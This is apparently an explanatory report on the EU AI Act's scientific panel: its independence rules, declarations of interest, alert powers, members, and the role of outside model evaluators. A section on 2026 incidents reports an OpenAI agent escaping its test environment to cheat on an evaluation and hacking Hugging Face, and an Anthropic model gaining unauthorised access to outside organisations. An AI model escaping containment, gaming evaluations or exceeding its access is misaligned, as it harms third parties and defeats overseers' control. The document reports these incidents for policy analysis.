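# Independent Evaluators and Industry-Affiliated Experts on AI Advisory Panels

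## Independent evaluators, industry experts and conflicts of interest

Governments and international bodies appoint outside experts to AI advisory panels. Much of the panels' work concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many kinds of task and can be built into many products. A few large companies develop the most capable models, and many of the people who know the technology best have worked for those companies, taken money from them or depended on them for access. Regulators, researchers and campaigners disagree over which of these people should sit on the panels.

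The main example is the European Union. Its 2024 AI Act places duties on providers, meaning those who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. In June 2026 the Commission announced that it had appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts to help with enforcement (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI, which raises the same question.

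### Why a regulator needs outside experts

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documentation from providers, run its own evaluations of their models and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

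Someone then has to assess what providers report. If a provider reports that its new model gives no meaningful help to a person planning a cyberattack, an official who wants to check this needs to know which tests would show it, whether the provider ran them properly and what a reassuring result would look like. These are research questions, and the answers change with each generation of models. Few officials have worked on any of the subjects on the agenda of the scientific panel's special meeting on 9 October 2026. According to the European Commission, the agenda covered incidents in which people lost control of models, the monitorability of models (roughly, how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

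The regulator also has less information than the providers, which hold the data, the logs and the models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading companies therefore largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that much of the expertise for designing tests is also in the private sector. Martino Lena adds that even what counts as compliance still depends partly on providers' own criteria and know-how. An official with no other source of advice would be judging a company by the company's own standards.

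Many governments let companies assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 provisions in places such as Canada, Singapore and Nigeria. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions fall into both groups because they let the company choose.

### What an evaluation is

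*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as a practical test of an AI model or system, meant to establish what it can do, how safe it is and what risks it carries. Two common types are capability tests and safeguard tests.

A capability test measures how well a model performs a task. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes a simple format in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Testers hide a "flag", such as a short string of text, inside a target computer system. They give the model software tools to act on that system and tell it to find the flag. If the model finds it, a program records a success. The testers repeat the exercise with other tasks, some easy and some with many steps, and compare the results with those of human experts or earlier models. A high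 score is evidence that the model has skills an attacker could use. A low score on one type of task is only limited evidence that the model lacks such skills, because the Institute found that the same model can do badly in one area of cybersecurity and much better in another.

A safeguard test checks whether the protections around a model work. In a refusal test, testers give the model requests it ought to turn down, such as requests for help with a crime, and count how many it refuses. They may then reword the requests to try to get past the refusals, and count again. Testers call this kind of deliberate attack red-teaming. If the model refuses far fewer of the reworded requests, the safeguard works against careless users but not determined ones.

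Both types depend heavily on the skill of the tester. A model may fail a task with its ordinary settings but succeed once testers improve the instructions, give it extra training or connect it to better tools. Evaluators call this work capability elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government evaluators, warns that poor elicitation can lead testers to misjudge a model badly. They may miss abilities it has, or tune their methods so closely to the test that the model looks better than it is. The time available also matters. The AI Security Institute says its quickest automated tests take a few days and its most thorough ones take several weeks. A regulator therefore needs to know who produced a test result and how much effort they put into it.

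### Who does the testing

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, places testing on a spectrum based on how independent the tester is from the developer. In first-party evaluation, the developer does its own testing in-house. In second-party evaluation, a contractor hired by the developer does the testing, and in third-party evaluation, people independent of the developer do it.

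A tester's incentives change with its independence from the developer. A developer knows its own model best but gains from a favourable result. A contractor brings an outside perspective but may want another contract. Even an independent organisation can come to rely on steady demand from the companies it assesses, which Thurnherr and colleagues warn could push it towards favourable findings.

A third-party evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a model's capabilities, risks or safeguards and is neither its developer nor its customer. People often use the term loosely to include firms that the developer pays. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says its member firms can implement "third-party assessments" to confirm their safety claims and supplement their own expertise. Some arrangements are hard to classify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists among recent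 developments an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the safety of each other's systems. Each company was an outsider to the other's model, but also a competitor with similar commercial interests. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 the same two companies promised to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories with "employee-like" privileges. Those evaluators may see far more of a model than other outsiders do, but they will work on the company's premises and largely on its terms.

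Being outside a company is necessary but not sufficient for independence. Adan and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which independent evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their computing power. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests over time. The AI Office takes a narrower view that is easier to check. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, says that evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

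### Testing, advising and representing

Debates about "independent experts" often run together three different jobs. EU law keeps them apart.

- **Testing a model.** A provider may engage an external evaluator to test its model, or the Commission may appoint independent experts to test it on the Commission's behalf. The product is a set of findings about one model. When the AI Office invited evaluators to a workshop on their qualifications, its *Call for participants* (2026) carried a disclaimer that the event did not concern the requirements for the scientific panel or for experts whom the Commission appoints to run tests.
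- **Advising a regulator as an independent expert.** This is the job of the scientific panel. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, its members warn the AI Office of possible systemic risks (broadly, large-scale harms from the most capable models), help to develop methods of evaluation and advise on how to classify models. They may not seek or take instructions from anyone.
- **Representing an interested party.** This happens in the advisory forum, a separate body in which Article 67 of the Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. The European Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applicants in industry, civil society and academia.

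A company's representative sits on the advisory forum because of their industry tie, and everybody knows they speak for the company. On the scientific panel, the same tie could be a reason to doubt a member's independence, because members serve in a personal capacity and the AI Office expects their own judgement.

One person can also hold two of these jobs at once. A panel member might test a model for the Commission and then have to comment on its risks as an adviser. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs how the panel works, addresses this. Before giving a panel member a testing assignment, the Commission must consider whether it would affect the member's ability to carry out a current panel task impartially. If so, another member takes over the panel task.

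### What counts as a conflict of interest

The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) defines a conflict of interest as any situation where a person has an interest that "may compromise or be reasonably perceived to compromise" their "capacity to act independently and in the public interest" while advising the Commission on the panel's subject.

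The wording covers both actual and perceived conflicts. An expert who owns many shares in a provider has an actual conflict, because a warning about that provider's model could cost the expert money. A perceived conflict exists when a reasonable outsider would suspect that an expert's ties influence their advice, whether or not they do. An expert who left a provider two years ago and kept no shares may advise fairly and still face that suspicion. Neither kind of conflict requires proof that the advice was bad. The Commission says it makes panel members publish their interests to ensure trust in the panel's work, and suspicion, like bias, can damage that trust.

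An interest is not necessarily a conflict. Applicants to the panel sign a declaration of interests, which lists their ties. The Commission tells them that answering "yes" to a question does not disqualify them. Its staff review the answers and decide whether any tie creates a conflict for the work in question.

People can dispute a tie even when nobody has hidden it, as a recent appointment outside the panel shows. In June 2026 the Commission chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, chair of the German industrial group Siemens, to advise it on industrial uses of AI. *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reports the objections. Four civil society organisations complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman's page on the case, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), refers to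 an alleged conflict of interest, but the complaint alone does not establish that one exists.

The table below lists the main kinds of industry tie, meaning any link to a provider that could sway an expert, and the questions about each on the panel's declaration form.

| Industry tie | Example (hypothetical, except for Siemens) | What the EU declaration form asks |
|---|---|---|
| Current job | The chair of Siemens advises the Commission on industrial AI | Jobs and unpaid posts in the past five years |
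| Contract | A security researcher tests a provider's new models for a daily fee | Consultancy and advisory work in the past five years |
| Research grant | A provider pays for two doctoral students in a professor's laboratory | Support to the expert or the expert's research institution in the past five years |
| Shares | An engineer keeps stock in a provider after leaving it | Current holdings above €10,000 in one company, or at least 5% of the votes |
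| Free model access | A provider gives a university group free credits to run its models | Research support, which includes non-monetary support |
| Past job | An academic worked on a provider's safety team three years ago | Jobs in the past five years |
| Family member | An expert's husband works for a provider | Interests of a spouse, child or parent that could appear to undermine independence |
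| Funder who holds shares in a provider | A foundation that owns shares in a provider pays an evaluator's salary | No specific question about the funder's shares; a general question covers "other elements" |

These ties differ in strength, and their monetary value is a poor guide to which ones matter. A researcher whose whole project runs on a provider's free credits could lose the project if the provider withdrew them, even though the credits may seem trivial beside a salary. Adan and colleagues hold that an evaluator relying on such credits only partly controls its resources, whereas they count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own while it lasts. They also draw on work by Meredith Whittaker, who argued that researchers in this position feel pressure to avoid findings that might endanger their access, even when no one censors them.

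A tie through a funder is harder to classify. The expert may never have dealt with the provider, but the foundation that funds the expert's salary gains financially when the provider does. Whether this should count as a conflict of interest, and how far back a regulator should trace the funding, is disputed.

Some influences involve no payment. The declaration form asks about patents and about positions an applicant has publicly defended. Kalkar and colleagues are more concerned with friendships and shared assumptions, which a list of shareholdings would not reveal. Citing earlier research, they describe evaluators and company staff who move in the same professional and social circles and think about AI risk in similar ways.

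### The dispute over who should advise

People who know the most about AI models tend to have ties to the companies that make them. Those who have worked inside a provider have seen how it trains its models, what its internal tests find and which results are never published. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. Experts without any ties may know a lot about statistics, law or public health, but they often have to study the newest models from a distance. Even most outside evaluators get only "black-box" access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, meaning they can send a model questions and read its answers but cannot look inside. If a regulator excludes everyone with a tie, its panel may know the technology less well. If it admits them freely, the panel may favour the companies, or the public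 may think it does.

There are three main positions. Kai Zenner, who worked on the AI Act as an adviser in the European Parliament, has argued for giving seats to people from independent organisations that test models. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, has called in letters for excluding everyone with industry ties. Others would accept experts with ties if they declare them and the regulator balances the panel's membership as a whole.

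## The European Union's scientific panel: its powers, its independence rule and its members

The European Commission had to take a position in this dispute when it set up its scientific panel. The AI Act requires members to have "independence from any provider" but does not define it. The Commission defined it in an implementing regulation in March 2025, then worded it differently when it invited applications that June. How much the wording matters depends on members' powers, because a tie to a provider is more worrying in someone who can help trigger an investigation than in someone who can only comment on one.

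### Tasks and working methods

Most of the panel's tasks under Article 68 are advisory. For example, it helps decide which models belong in the Act's strictest category for general-purpose AI, models with systemic risk. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police AI products, can ask for the panel's help. The AI Office can also ask for help when it has to review a national measure against an AI system because another country disputes the measure.

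A few members of the 60-person panel draft each opinion. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission consults the panel's chair and may then appoint a rapporteur, who leads the task, and two contributors. It considers their expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and any security concerns. The Commission pays all three if the AI Office requested the task. Members can also start work themselves, including on a warning about a model, but the regulation provides no fee for that.

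The panel relies on the regulator for its administration. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the secretariat, which identifies and manages members' conflicts of interest. Members can adopt rules of procedure only if the secretariat proposes them and agrees to them. Members also recommend a chair and vice-chair, whom the Commission appoints. According to the Commission, they nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Members therefore depend on the Commission for assignments, fees and support, even if they are independent of providers.

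If at least three panel members request it, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise a hearing with interested parties. The secretariat must publish a list of the participants and the hearing's conclusions.

### Qualified alerts and requests for information

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. One such condition is having high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if the developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train the model.

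An alert allows the Commission to use its enforcement powers on the model. It can also lead the Commission to designate the model as one with systemic risk. The provider must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

If a few members suspect that a new model can break into hospital networks, they can write an alert giving their reasons, the relevant facts and the provider's contact details. Sending it requires a simple majority of all the panel's members, or 31 on a panel of 60, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by silence procedure, under which members who do not object by a deadline normally count as agreeing. If the panel used that procedure for alerts, 31 votes would be much easier to reach.

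The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers. It can ask for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not require it to explain why.

Members may want to see the provider's internal test results before voting, but the panel cannot demand them. Its rapporteur can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request them, but only if at least a third of the members (20 of 60) authorise this. The rapporteur must show that the task cannot be done without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It can refuse, but here it must give reasons. Since only an appointed rapporteur can make the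 request, members who begin an alert on their own initiative may first have to persuade the Commission to appoint one.

The AI Office gives only the rapporteur and contributors access to what the provider sends back, for a limited time, and only once the rapporteur has explained how they will keep the material confidential. It can refuse access at this stage as well.

| Step | Support needed on a panel of 60 | Where the AI Office can refuse |
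|---|---|---|
| Issue a qualified alert | 31 members | It can close the alert without taking any measure |
| Request information from a provider | A rapporteur, authorised by 20 members | It can find the request unnecessary or disproportionate |
| Read the information received | Open only to the rapporteur and two contributors | It can refuse if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality |
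| Help a national authority | A request from the authority | It can find the request unnecessary or disproportionate |

These limits make the choice of rapporteur and contributors important. If the rapporteur and two contributors obtain a provider's documents before a vote on an alert, the other 57 members must vote without reading them. Even if all three support the alert, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed must come from members who rely on their account. A rapporteur with a conflict of interest could therefore do more damage than an ordinary member with the same conflict.

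The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) criticised the AI Office's discretion while the rules were still in draft. Its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) asked for deadlines for the AI Office, publication of the AI Office's decisions on the panel's requests, and removal of the references to trade secrets, since professional secrecy already binds the members. The final regulation contains the two-week deadlines but keeps the references to trade secrets. It requires the AI Office to report its decisions on information requests to the AI Board, where the member states sit, but not to the public. Outsiders may therefore never learn that the AI Office refused the panel's request for a company's documents.

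### How the panel differs from the advisory forum

The Commission appointed the advisory forum on the same day as the panel, and both advise on the same law. They differ in size, subject matter and, most of all, how they treat interests. The forum's 174 members advise on matters such as technical standards and problems in applying the Act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The panel concentrates on general-purpose models and their risks, and only it can issue qualified alerts.

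At its meeting on 16 November 2026, the forum elected two co-chairs to represent competing interests, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the campaign group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Nunes Santos, chief operating officer of the Portuguese company Starkdata, represents commercial ones.

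Starkdata sells a data analysis platform that uses AI, so it is probably a provider under the Act. If so, its chief operating officer can lead the forum but could hardly join the panel. The forum lets companies give the Commission their views openly, which weakens one argument for also seating their staff on the panel. But it does not help the panel find people who know how companies build models.

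### How the independence rule changed

The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation in 2024. According to ICCL's submission, the draft said experts "shall not have financial or other interests" in a provider. Taken literally, this would have excluded anyone who owned a single share in an AI company. The draft also listed "absence of conflict of interest" among the selection criteria.

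ICCL pointed out an inconsistency in the draft. One passage required the chair and secretariat to consider "possible conflicts of interests" when choosing rapporteurs, although members with conflicts were not supposed to be on the panel. ICCL wanted the Commission to delete that passage and make any declared conflict an automatic bar. Instead, the Commission kept the passage in the final regulation and dropped "absence of conflict of interest" from the criteria. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, reported "significant changes" from the draft on conflicts of interest.

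| Text | Rule on ties to providers |
|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | Experts must demonstrate "independence from any provider" |
| Draft regulation, 2024 | No "financial or other interests" in a provider |
| Final regulation, March 2025 | No job or contract with a provider during the term of office "which could affect" independence |
| Call for applications, June 2025 | No job or contract with a provider, from application to the end of the term |

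The final rule is narrower than the draft in two ways. It covers only employment and contracts, so owning shares no longer disqualifies anyone automatically. It also adds the words "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". These may limit the ban to jobs and contracts that could sway the expert, or they may simply explain the ban, on the assumption that any job or contract with a provider could sway someone. Under the first reading, the words change what the rule bans, and the Commission can excuse a tie that it considers trivial.

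Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* quoted the ban on jobs and contracts without the qualifier. The European Commission's call for applications left it out too, ruling out anyone who worked for a provider or had a contract with one. The call also applied the ban from the day of application, whereas the regulation covers only the term of office.

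The call cannot amend the regulation, but the regulation lets the Commission set selection criteria in the call. The Commission could therefore reject an applicant over a minor contract that the regulation might have allowed. Its power to dismiss a sitting member for signing such a contract is less clear. The call provides for dismissing members who no longer meet the independence requirements, but a member could argue that the regulation sets those requirements and that the contract could not affect their judgement.

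### What members must declare

The Commission relies on declarations and case-by-case review for ties other than jobs and contracts. The declaration form has eight headings, which cover jobs, funding, investments, family ties, legal representation and places on managing or scientific advisory bodies.

The form's five-year period, which also applies to advisory posts and expert testimony, is long enough to cover most people who moved from a large AI company into research or policy during the recent boom. But a researcher who left a provider in August 2020 and applied in September 2025 would not have had to list the job under the employment heading.

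The €10,000 threshold for investments applies to each company separately, so a person with €9,000 in each of five AI companies holds €45,000 in the industry but has no investments to list. The final heading, which covers anything else that could appear to undermine the applicant's independence, might include these holdings, but the applicant decides whether it does.

The declaration form has no column for the size of a grant, fee or shareholding. The published declarations may therefore show that a company supported a professor's laboratory, but not whether it paid for a workshop or for half the staff. The Commission can ask applicants for additional documents, and the AI Office also checks public information, such as publications, for possible conflicts of interest.

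If Commission staff find a conflict, the call allows them to reject the applicant or appoint the person with restrictions. A restricted member may have to miss certain meetings, stay out of the drafting of an opinion, or abstain from discussing and voting on particular items. The Commission was therefore prepared to accept some members with conflicts. Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change, and the Commission can dismiss those who do not.

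### Applying the rule to hard cases

The rule's wording clearly bars current employees of OpenAI or Google, but it is less clear how it applies to many of the people with the most relevant experience.

An engineer may work for a testing company that a provider pays to examine its models. The engineer does not work for the provider and has not signed the contract, so on a literal reading the engineer satisfies both the regulation and the call, even if the provider's fees cover most of the engineer's salary. That could change if the provider made the engineer sign a personal confidentiality agreement before granting access, because that agreement is itself a contract.

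The declaration may not reveal much either. The engineer must name the testing company as an employer, but no question specifically covers an employer's customers. Applicants must declare support that a provider gave to their "research entity", but it is unclear whether that includes payment for tests. The Commission could still find a conflict, because the Act requires independence in general terms and the declaration has a catch-all heading.

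Whether a professor with a company grant passes the literal test depends largely on who signed the agreement. Universities often sign for their staff, in which case the professor has no contract with the company and passes. A professor who accepted a personal fellowship or a consultancy from the same company would have a contract. The money might pay for the same doctoral students in both cases, so the signature is a poor measure of how much the professor depends on the company. The declaration works better because the professor must list the support whether it went to them or to their institution.

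A former employee of a provider may still own shares in it. The regulation has no cooling-off period between working for a company and judging it, so this person could join the panel the week after leaving. Ordinary shares do not make their owner an employee, and they do not obviously create the kind of contract with the company that the rule covers. The 2024 draft would have excluded this person. Under the final rule, the person declares any holding above the threshold and the Commission decides whether to impose restrictions. A large holding would be an actual conflict of interest, so the change from draft to final text made the most difference in this case.

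Anyone with a ChatGPT account has a contract with OpenAI, because they have accepted its terms of service. The call bars all contracts with providers, so read literally it would exclude nearly every AI researcher in Europe. The regulation avoids this if "which could affect" limits the ban, since an ordinary subscription gives nobody a reason to protect the company. This is the best argument for the qualifier, but a narrower exception for standard consumer contracts would have solved the same problem without leaving room to excuse larger contracts.

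The Act's definition of a provider covers those who offer their models "free of charge", so a university that releases a language model to the public may be a provider. All its professors would then be employees of a provider, including law professors who had nothing to do with the model, and the call, read literally, would exclude them all. Under the regulation, the Commission could decide that the university job does not affect a professor's judgement of other providers' models, and ask the professor to stand aside if the panel considered the university's own model.

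In all five cases, the outcome depends more on how Commission staff use their discretion than on the wording of the rule. Critics of the final text object to this.

### Who the members are

The Commission accepted applications until 14 September 2025 and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026. It required at least four-fifths of the members, or 48 people, to be nationals of EU countries or of the European Free Trade Association countries in the European Economic Area (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). No country in this group could have more than three members. The Commission's list has 49 members from this group, including at least one from every EU country. The other eleven are nationals of Australia, Canada, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States.

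The rule is based on nationality, regardless of where experts live or who employs them. A Swedish or German citizen who works for an American or British testing organisation counts towards the European share. The rule is therefore a weaker limit than it might seem on the panel's links to the places where most leading AI companies and evaluators work.

According to the European Commission's page, most members work in academia and the rest work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. The page does not list industry among members' current employers. However, when the Commission announced the appointments, it included industry among the fields in which members had experience.

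The Commission's page links to a single file of members' biographies and declarations. The affiliations below come instead from employers' announcements and members' public careers. They do not provide a full count of members by type of employer or show how many members declare grants, contracts or shares.

Several of the panel's members come from universities and research institutes. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, counts ten of its members on the panel, about a sixth of the panel. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo are academics at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Two more members, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, used to belong to the centre. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany announced the selection of Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin.

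Other members come from organisations that specialise in AI risk. Mantas Mazeika is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, according to CAIS's *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, whose researchers look for weaknesses in models and their safeguards. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, which the regulation allows because its ban covers only jobs held during the term.

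The Commission thus appointed people from external testing organisations, and it did not treat past work for a provider as disqualifying. But members' independence is hard to judge from their job titles, because "academia" covers both a philosopher with no outside funding and a computer scientist whose students depend on a company's grant.

Members are also concentrated in a few institutions, and five of the 60 have worked at one Cambridge centre. This overlap could produce the shared assumptions that concern Kalkar and colleagues, though it is not an industry tie. The regulation does not limit how many members can come from one institution.

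### The panel's work up to November 2026

The panel started work as the AI Office was taking on its enforcement powers with a small staff. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The panel has more members than the unit, but they have other jobs.

The panel's first substantial work concerned two incidents from the summer of 2026 involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents,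 but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent requests for information.

The AI Act may not cover such incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law applies to models that escape while a company is still testing them, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute this. The Act's definition of a provider depends on placing a system or model on the market, and a model under test may not be on the market yet.

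The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. It then contributed questions for the AI Office's requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe every instance in which a model had breached containment, the barriers that keep it inside its test environment. The AI Office also asked whether any incident had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices.

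Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission wanted information about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel had discussed that subject on 9 October, but the Commission has not identified which questions came from panel members.

The panel did not need its formal powers for this because the AI Office was already questioning the companies and included the members' questions in its own requests. No rapporteur had to collect the support of 20 colleagues, and the Commission does not mention a qualified alert in its account of the work. Members made a real contribution by influencing what the AI Office asked, but the office kept control of the requests. The episode does not show how the office would respond if the panel asked for something the office did not want to pursue.

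The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, in Brussels and online. It was the first that members attended in person. The AI Office briefed them on its enforcement actions and the subjects where it wanted scientific advice, and invited them to propose other topics. The members then discussed the scope of their first projects, on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and other social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

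## The case for seating outside evaluators

Kai Zenner (2025) argued in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that an effective panel "necessarily requires independent third-party evaluators". He meant people outside the leading companies, such as academics and think tank staff, who have uncovered the capabilities and risks of models. He would accept some members with industry ties if enough others had none. Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, and advises him on digital policy, but he wrote in a personal capacity. He published the piece on 31 October 2025, about seven weeks after applications to the scientific panel closed.

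Zenner also wanted members in their twenties and thirties who work on the newest models. He pointed to the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. He credited much of its adoption to the vice-chairs of the drafting groups, who had hands-on expertise and worked long hours.

### National quotas and generalists

Zenner blamed member states for pressing the Commission to include national quotas in the panel's rules. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert ready for the newest models. He wanted the Commission to use an exception in the rules that removes a country's guaranteed seat if no applicant meets the criteria or if filling the seat would leave gaps in the panel's expertise.

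Malta and Cyprus have one member each on the European Commission's list of members. Liechtenstein has none, though the list does not show whether anyone from there applied. The guarantee of one seat per country takes up at most 30 of the 60 seats, so the maximum of three per country may have affected the selection more. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden all have three members, so the Commission could not have added a fourth evaluator from any of them, however good. It filled 11 of the 12 seats open to people from outside the European group. Without a list of rejected applicants, outsiders cannot tell whether the quotas kept better candidates off the panel.

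Zenner also complained that earlier EU expert groups had included only AI generalists, who were close to debates about public services but far from advanced technology. He called their results "rather mixed" but did not name the groups or describe their mistakes, so this complaint rests on his own experience of Brussels. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* makes a similar argument about the AI Office's staff. It notes that the British and American AI safety institutes had a performance target for recruiting people with experience at leading AI companies. That supports hiring specialists, but from inside the companies, whereas Zenner wanted people who had tested models from outside.

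### The argument step by step

Zenner did not set out his reasoning in stages, but it appears to run as follows:

1. The panel has to judge claims about safety that rest on tests of models.
2. Developers run many of these tests and have an interest in the results.
3. People learn to judge such tests mainly by running them.
4. The panel therefore needs some members who have tested models from outside the companies.

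Much of the panel's work depends on tests. The European Commission put evaluation at the top of the eight areas of expertise in its call for applicants, and evaluations are among the panel's first projects. The attack on Hugging Face also began with a test. According to Stan, two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship Sol, used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of a test environment so they could cheat on an evaluation. Someone who has built such environments would know which barriers to ask about. But the panel also needs a hardware specialist to estimate how much computing power a developer used to train a model, and a lawyer to decide whether an unreleased model falls under the Act.

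Developers' interest in the results is hard to dispute. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told a workshop in October 2024 that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that developers who give outsiders access to non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. An interest does not make a result wrong, and a developer that overlooks a dangerous fault may suffer for it later, but someone still has to examine how the developer ran the test.

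The claim that people learn to judge tests by running them is more open to question. It depends on how much of a tester's skill an intelligent outsider could learn by reading the results.

### Elicitation

Besides giving a model better instructions and extra training, testers can elicit its capabilities by adjusting settings, such as how varied its answers are, or by getting round its safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute. They can also build a scaffold, which is software that lets the model browse the internet, manage files or try again after an error. The Institute says its tests still fall far short of what a determined user could achieve.

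Testers also decide how long a model may work on each task. They measure this in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

Suppose a provider decides to strengthen its safeguards if a new model solves 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The model solves 40, and the provider reports that the model is below the limit. An outside tester then repeats the test with better methods for drawing out the model's abilities.

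| Set-up | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The provider's test, with 1 million tokens per task | 40 |
| The same test after the tester installs missing software packages | 44 |
| The same, with 10 million tokens per task | 55 |
| The same, with 50 million tokens per task | 63 |

The tester has not changed the model, but it is now well over the limit.

The example is invented, but each increase matches the size of a real one. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing packages. The AI Security Institute measured a gain of about 25% on software engineering tasks when it raised the token limit from 1 million to 10 million. Models solved about 8% of the institute's own cyber tasks only when they had budgets of 10 million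 tokens or more. These results come from different tests, so a real model would not necessarily gain from all three changes.

A generalist could easily miss the problem, because the provider's figure of 40 is accurate for the set-up it used. The provider may have run every task ten times and calculated a narrow margin of error. A statistician checking the calculation would find nothing wrong, because the margin covers only chance variation, and a missing package affects every run in the same way. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains that testers need large samples to measure a model's average performance, but to find the upper limit of its abilities, they need to see what it can do with enough resources to work around incidental failures.

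An experienced tester would ask for the logs, the step-by-step records of each attempt. The tester might find that the model repeatedly tried to use a package that was not installed, or ran out of tokens partway through a promising attack.

Logs can also show that a score is too high. *Log analysis* describes agents that found the exact answers to tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, in solutions posted online. *Open-World Evaluations* warns that developers increasingly train models on tasks that resemble the tests, so a model that scores well may not do as well at real work. A tester who only tried to raise scores would miss both problems.

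This doesn't prove that only testers can judge tests, since anyone can learn to ask about token limits once someone has pointed them out. The AI Security Institute points them out in one of its own reports, where it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time and says that this understates what they can do. But the right questions change as models improve. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do* reports that newer models gain disproportionately from larger budgets, so a limit that was generous for an old model may be too low for its successor.

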